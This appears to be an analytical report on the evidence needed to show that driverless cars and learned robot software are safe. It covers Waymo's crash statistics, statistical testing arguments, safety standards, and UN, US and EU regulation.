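If a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, testers can give it an even chance of running for a thousand more. A repair can introduce a new fault, so they cannot simply count the old hours towards the repaired program.

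Human driving sets a far easier safety target than flight control. At 25 mph, the American death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours of driving, roughly 2,700 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example. A large fleet can therefore drive the necessary miles, and one fleet has now driven nearly as many as Kalra and Paddock asked for.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and weighting the records towards the districts where its cars drive most. The table gives the rounded number of crashes, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts as if the human benchmark were exact.

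| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The count includes crashes that other drivers caused. The most injury crashes were avoided at junctions, with 15 where human drivers would have had 404. The smallest percentage reduction was 48%, for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

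These figures are Waymo's own, but outsiders can check the arithmetic because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the federal reports. The method has also passed peer review. The latest journal paper to use it, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

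The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Companies must report even the lightest contact, so IIHS staff read the federal reports on 736 automated-vehicle crashes and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. The check is not fully independent, since IIHS used Waymo's mileage and Waymo lists the institute among its research partners.

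The two studies' results are further apart for San Francisco. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a reduction of only 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix, and a rate 4% above that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city. The results may both be right, because the IIHS figures include crashes without injuries. But Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is about the same as its average elsewhere. The reduction is large because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high as the one for Phoenix, so that benchmark deserves more scrutiny than the others.

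### Are there enough miles for a claim about deaths?

Distance driven cannot yet stand in for proof, as Waymo itself says. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, but any would be among its three crashes with serious injury or worse. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would be slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million.

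The national death rate is the wrong benchmark because it includes country roads and freeways, while Waymo's count covers city streets. Being close to 275 million miles therefore means little. If deaths per mile on those city streets were half the national average, the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

The national death rate is also too strict a benchmark in one respect. When two cars collide and someone dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars, but a company that counts every fatal crash involving its cars counts that death against its own miles alone. Waymo illustrates the size of the effect with ordinary crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were involved in one. A fair benchmark for deaths would count vehicles in fatal crashes on similar streets.

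The drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since serious injuries and deaths mostly have the same causes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is weaker because Waymo ran the simulations and chose the location.

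### What the averages leave out

Waymo pools the miles driven by every version of its software, which gives the comparison more statistical power. But its cars now run only the latest version, and an update can make their driving worse, as one did around school buses in August 2025. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 4 million a week in the spring. At that pace, a single version would have to run for 16 months with no changes and no deaths to reach 275 million miles.

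The count also covers only some roads and places. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Waymo already operates in more than ten cities, so the count leaves out several places where it carries passengers.

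Critics also dispute the comparison with all human drivers. Infobae reports their objection that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's results may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than the latest generation of human-driven cars. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

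Another dispute concerns unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, human drivers would be expected to have 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

Rare disasters are a more serious gap. Imagine a fleet that never kills anyone in ordinary traffic but has a shared fault that kills 30 people once every 2 billion miles on average, perhaps during an evacuation. Its death rate is 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human rate, yet it has an 87% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The formula assumes failures are independent, but cars with identical software do not fail independently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses tests in which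 one result affects the chances of the next, and finds that consecutive failures call for more further testing than the same number of scattered failures.

### Adding what engineers know about the design

The RAND calculation leaves out anything known about the car before the test. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which states how probable each failure rate was before the test, and adjust it according to the results. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, and with no deaths to learn from, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires engineers to state only one belief, such as being 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then searches all the priors that fit this belief and uses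 the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

In the worst case, a car that misses its goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because testing would soon expose a much worse car. If 90 of 100 designs with equally good evidence behind them meet the goal, the other 10 are then about as dangerous as human drivers. After each design drives 69 million miles, about 89 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones (47%) will have had no deaths. A design that has come through without a death therefore has about a 95% probability of being good. Without the 90% prior, 95% confidence took 275 million miles, and it meant only that a bad fleet would probably have failed the test.

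If engineers are only 10% confident beforehand, 90 of the 100 designs are bad, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. Under the other assumptions that Zhao and colleagues make, one death would raise the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because in the worst case a car that had met its goal would almost never kill anyone.

They also calculate how many more miles a car needs to drive if it moves to a new city after 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software, depending on how sure engineers are that it is no more dangerous than the old one.

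The argument then depends on whether engineers can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system, verified by conventional methods, that backs up the learned software. But the backup can miss the same child that the perception network missed, which limits the confidence it can give. A developer's good record with earlier products also gives limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all *n* earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier products that all met their targets, and no developer has eight earlier driverless cars with proven death rates. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses predicting extremely rare accidents often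 turn out to be wrong.

Each mile counts equally for learned and rule-based software. The formula contains only distance and deaths, and Butler and Finelli's calculation of testing time, which they made for hand-written programs, does not depend on what is inside the software. But engineers who have proved a braking rule correct can justify a higher prior confidence than engineers who have only tested a network, so they may need fewer miles. The result applies to the vehicle as a whole. Waymo's record is strong evidence for the safety of a vehicle that contains a great deal of learned software, but it cannot show how much the networks contributed.

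### Why robots have no such record

Waymo is unusual even among carmakers, because other operators do not have to disclose comparable mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator that files federal crash reports, but without mileage it can only compare which types of crash are most common, not how often they happen. Adding up incidents from different places also creates errors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that all the miles were driven in California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

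Robots have no agreed unit of use for calculating failure rates. Miles suit a delivery robot, but lifts might suit a warehouse arm and operations a surgical robot. Hours would work for all of them, but an hour behind a safety fence is hardly comparable to an hour in a kitchen with a toddler. Littlewood and Strigini list several ways to state a reliability requirement, including failures per hour, failures per demand and the chance of completing a mission, and the right one depends on the task. A general-purpose robot may change tasks several times a day, and each task needs its own human baseline. Police record car crashes in much the same way everywhere, but nobody keeps similar records of how often people scald someone while carrying soup.

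This is less of a problem for some robots because their reliability targets are lower. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles on farms or industrial sites, where a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. Engineers who are already 90% confident that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or better could support the 1 in 1,000 claim with fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles. Surgical robots might also have a modest target. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A hospital would need to compare the robot with surgeons who operated on equally difficult cases to show that it had reduced the risk.

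## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for?

A manufacturer can rarely run a machine for hundreds of millions of miles, or through thousands of operations, before selling it. Most safety standards therefore require evidence about how engineers designed and tested the machine. The older standards suit software that people write line by line from written requirements, and some of their steps make no sense for a trained network.

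### From a written requirement to a line of code

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the main standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars. Engineers first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, such as brakes that respond too late. They rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily people could still avoid harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, and D has the strictest development rules. A driverless car has no driver to step in, which tends to raise the level.

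Engineers write requirements for each hazard and add detail until a programmer can work from them. For the parked van, the top requirement might be that the car can always stop before the nearest point where a pedestrian could appear. A software requirement would give the stopping-distance formula, the half-second delay and the braking rate. A programmer writes a function that calculates the permitted speed, and a reviewer checks the function against the requirement. Testers try speeds just below and just above 12.6 mph with 6 metres of clear road. Engineers also record which requirement each function implements.

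DO-178C, the equivalent for aircraft software, follows the same pattern. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that does not affect safety. At the stricter levels, engineers must write low-level requirements so detailed that a programmer needs no further information to write the code. At level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code brakes when the car is "too fast and not yet braking", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

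Engineers can't write low-level requirements for a trained pedestrian detector, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. They therefore can't check the network's weights against those requirements or trace the weights back to them. Branch coverage also means little for a neural network.

Much of the older process still applies. Engineers can analyse the hazards of a missed pedestrian in the usual way. They can also write the program that multiplies the image by the weights as they would any other code, and verify its arithmetic, memory use and timing. Even if that program has no faults, the system may still miss a child because of errors in the weights.

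### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but Uber's software in Tempe largely did what its engineers had designed it to do. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the design is inadequate for a situation or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, such as a low sun behind a pedestrian. They then change the design or keep the car out of those conditions, and continue searching for unknown hazards. The standard suits rule-based software as well as it suits neural networks, since the inadequacies it covers include a missing rule for jaywalkers.

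Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to roughly estimate what share of future hazardous events will be of a kind they have not recorded. If testers record 1,000 hazardous events, and 12 are of kinds that occurred only once, then about 12 in 1,000 future hazardous events will be of a new kind. The estimate works only if future driving resembles the test drives.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS is a specification that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) To follow it, engineers set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data suit them, and keep checking performance after release. UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, covers the safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many topics the case must address but sets no minimum mileage or detection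 rate. The UN's expert group on AI in vehicles includes all of these documents in its reading list, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

### Two branches of a safety case

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes separate safety cases for different uses of the company's trucks. A case for trucks with a human operator on board includes claims about hiring and training operators, which the case for driverless trucks leaves out.

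The table shows two branches that might belong to the case for the car passing the parked van. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Learned pedestrian detector | Rule-based speed limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On dry streets in daylight, it misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who are at least half visible and within 30 metres | It never permits a speed from which the car cannot stop within the clear distance it receives |
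| Argument | The test represents the permitted streets, and the detector passed | The formula excludes unsafe speeds, and the code follows the formula |
| Data evidence | Checked labels; images covering the known kinds of pedestrian, street and light | Brake measurements with a full load and worn tyres |
| Test evidence | 30,000 separate encounters without a miss | Proof of the formula, tests of every branch, timing tests |
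| Monitor | Lidar check that brakes for anything solid ahead | Check that the car slows as commanded |
| Remaining doubt | Unlisted kinds of pedestrian; causes that defeat camera and lidar together | Slippery roads; obstacles missing from the distance it receives |

The 30,000 encounters come from the same formula as the 275 million miles. If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 encounters without a miss would be about 5%. Thirty images of one person count as one encounter, because the detector is likely to make the same mistake in all of them. If 1 in 10,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, the test includes about three wheelchair users. To support the same claim for wheelchair users, engineers would need 30,000 encounters with them.

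The evidence should also include the versions of the detector that failed testing. Suppose engineers train 20 versions, all slightly less reliable than required, and give each a fresh test of this kind. The chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. An assessor who sees only the successful test can't tell whether the detector improved or got lucky.

If the detector misses no pedestrians in a test, the test also can't show whether the lidar monitor would catch a miss. Engineers could instead test the monitor on pedestrians that earlier versions of the detector missed. If it caught 59 out of 59, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such misses, although a newer detector may miss different pedestrians.

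More test drives would add little to the limiter's proof. The important evidence is about the brakes. At 12.6 mph, a car that slows at 3 metres per second squared instead of 5 needs 8.1 metres to stop, which is 2.1 metres too many. A few days on a wet test track would reveal that. Engineers could then change the braking rate in the formula, see which requirement they had altered and repeat the proof, whereas if they retrained the detector they would have to repeat the encounters. A document from the UN's AI group, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh verification, validation and assessment before the manufacturer sends it to cars.

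The limiter's branch is stronger on its own, but the car needs both branches, because the limiter takes its clear distance from perception.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including those that may hand control back to a person. The rules comprise a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which share the same technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation will bind the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals. This group includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and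 Canada can choose to put into national law.

Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must submit a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks throughout the product's life. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the assessing authority checks whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must show their simulators are credible, monitor performance after release, and fit a recorder for safety-relevant data.

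These requirements leave much to the assessor's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum's March session that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. "Competent and careful" is also hard to quantify. A car that brakes faster than any human when a child steps out from behind a van may still be less careful than a driver who slows down before reaching the van. NHTSA is considering a similar question about the Waymo crash in Santa Monica, namely whether the car was careful enough.

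The binding UN Regulation, numbered 185 in draft, was not yet in force in early December 2026. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months to object from the formal notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026). The draft fails only if more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the June vote. Once in force, it will not automatically allow driverless vehicles on public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

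The European Union already has approval rules for automated driving systems. A system must meet performance requirements and pass tests, and its manufacturer must show in documents that it is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The EU should be able to adopt the UN approach with few changes, because its rules also include a safety management system. China's representative told the UN's working party in January that China's national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

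### The United States and California

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate or seek a recall if a defect appears later. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force. The existing standards mostly concern the vehicle's equipment. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems.

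NHTSA has taken several steps towards more specific evidence, though none obliges a developer to submit a safety case. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating and overseeing these vehicles (NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025)). A year later it asked for comments on the UN template. Each signatory is expected to start a national process for adopting such a template, and to give the forum written reasons if it cannot (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). In July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance. The new version may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, and the public can comment until July 31, 2027.

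California has required permits for longer. The state's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Under the deployment rules that took effect in 2018, the manufacturer had to define the operational design domain, summarise its testing and certify that it was satisfied the cars were safe, so the company largely decided how much testing was enough. The department's main power is to withdraw permission, as it did for freeways in November 2026. A state law passed in 2024 also lets police, from July 2026, issue manufacturers with notices of traffic violations by their driverless cars, which should give the department more evidence about everyday driving.

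### Learned software in aircraft

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's software before it flies passengers, so they have to deal with the gap in DO-178C. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has developed a process called learning assurance to substitute for the missing low-level requirements. Engineers specify the conditions in which the network will operate and the data it needs. They check the data for errors and gaps, keep the test data separate from the training data, and verify the trained network. They verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, since the conversion can change its output.

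In November 2025, EASA issued a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation. It distinguishes systems that assist a person from those that share decisions with one, and leaves more advanced automation for later. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an EU law of July 2026 amended the civil aviation regulation, which is EASA's legal basis, along with the rules on AI.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began working on a joint process for machine learning in 2019. SAE calls the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It concentrates on networks that engineers train and freeze before installation, so that the software on an aircraft matches the version the regulator examined. Learning assurance still doesn't show an assessor what an individual weight is for. It relies instead on evidence about the data and the tests, much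 like the detector's branch in the table.

### Robots and self-evolving safety components

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and the finished installation, including fences, grippers and people. The revision includes guidance on robots that work alongside people, such as how to limit the force of contact or slow the robot as someone approaches. Engineers can meet a requirement to keep robots and people a set distance apart with a simple monitor. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a program checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator, using limits derived from standards for collaborative robots.

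The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Under its first annex, an independent body must assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning before the manufacturer can sell them. The manufacturer of a conventional logic unit that performs a safety function can generally assess it alone by following the relevant European standards. In a warehouse robot with the two components from the table, a self-evolving person detector would therefore need an outside assessment, but the speed limiter might not need one.

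The word "self-evolving" makes the distinction less clear than it looks. It plainly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory, but fits a network with frozen weights much less well, even though that network is just as hard to specify. If regulators read the word narrowly, manufacturers could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the weights, and people near the robot would still depend on a component that nobody can check line by line. Freezing does help, because the tests at least apply to the version in use.

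The July 2026 law also changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the EU's AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery, so manufacturers should not need two separate assessments. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without them for up to 18 months. During that time, AI systems that meet the relevant standards under the AI Act can count as meeting the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

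Whether an AI system counts as a safety component under the EU AI Act now depends on its purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only to improve performance or convenience does not qualify. A network that stops a robot arm when a person approaches would therefore meet the definition, but one that helps the arm pack boxes faster probably would not, even though a bad movement could injure someone. This encourages manufacturers to put safety functions in a separate monitor, and makes that monitor more important because the packing network may receive less scrutiny.

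### Understanding the design or measuring the results

These differences reflect a dispute about what should justify confidence in a system. Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence to rest as far as possible on understanding how the system works, which they call the dependability perspective. In the most critical systems, they note, engineers typically have to justify a failure rate below one in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot do that, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of the hazards, the design and how the code implements it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for neural networks, so they propose trusting the networks as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler components that engineers can understand.

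Engineers have treated other software this way for years, putting commercial programs of uncertain quality into critical systems and building checks around them. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose supporters seek assurance for the network itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that these supporters often fail to assess realistically how much harm a failure could do and how much confidence is needed.

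The practical difference is how much credit a safety case gives to the network. Suppose the lidar monitor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the learned detector misses 1 in 10,000 in tests. An assessor who gives the detector no credit can accept only the monitor's rate. If the assessor assumes that the two fail independently and trusts the detector to miss no more than 1 in 100, the joint rate is 1 in 100,000. Accepting the detector's full test result under the same assumption gives a joint rate of 1 in 10 million, which is 10,000 times lower than the monitor's rate alone.

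Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a car cannot fully follow their approach. Its guards usually depend on learned perception too, so they conclude that both perspectives are needed. They propose layers in which a guard may use a neural network, provided that simpler or different systems guard it in turn and the last layer is conventional. They also suggest "micro-ODDs", operating domains much narrower than the vehicle's overall one. A detector's micro-ODD might be a single type of well-lit crossing, where engineers could test it far more thoroughly than across a whole city.

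The opposing case is that results matter more than explanations. Society lets people drive after a short test, without understanding their brains, and takes away their licences if they drive badly. Measured results also include failures that no engineer thought to analyse. Understanding the code did not prevent Elaine Herzberg's death, whereas Waymo's record shows far fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused. But companies have to expose the public to the risk before they have a safety record.

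Much of the disagreement arises because people need to justify different failure rates. Crash counts can support a claim about injuries on city streets but not one about flight control, so different industries have good reason to use different evidence.

Aviation relies most on evidence that the design is understood, as DO-178C requires, although learning assurance accepts more evidence from data. American regulators rely heavily on crash reports, investigations and recalls after deployment. The UN rules combine a human benchmark and monitoring in service with a safety case that can include evidence from the design or from data.

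Under the UN rules, assessors will have to decide how far to rely on a neural network, and they have little guidance. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the proposal for the UN's AI group warned that approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how developers build AI systems. The group has since started a reference document but needed an extra year, and the document is now due in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*). The binding UN Regulation could take effect about five months earlier.
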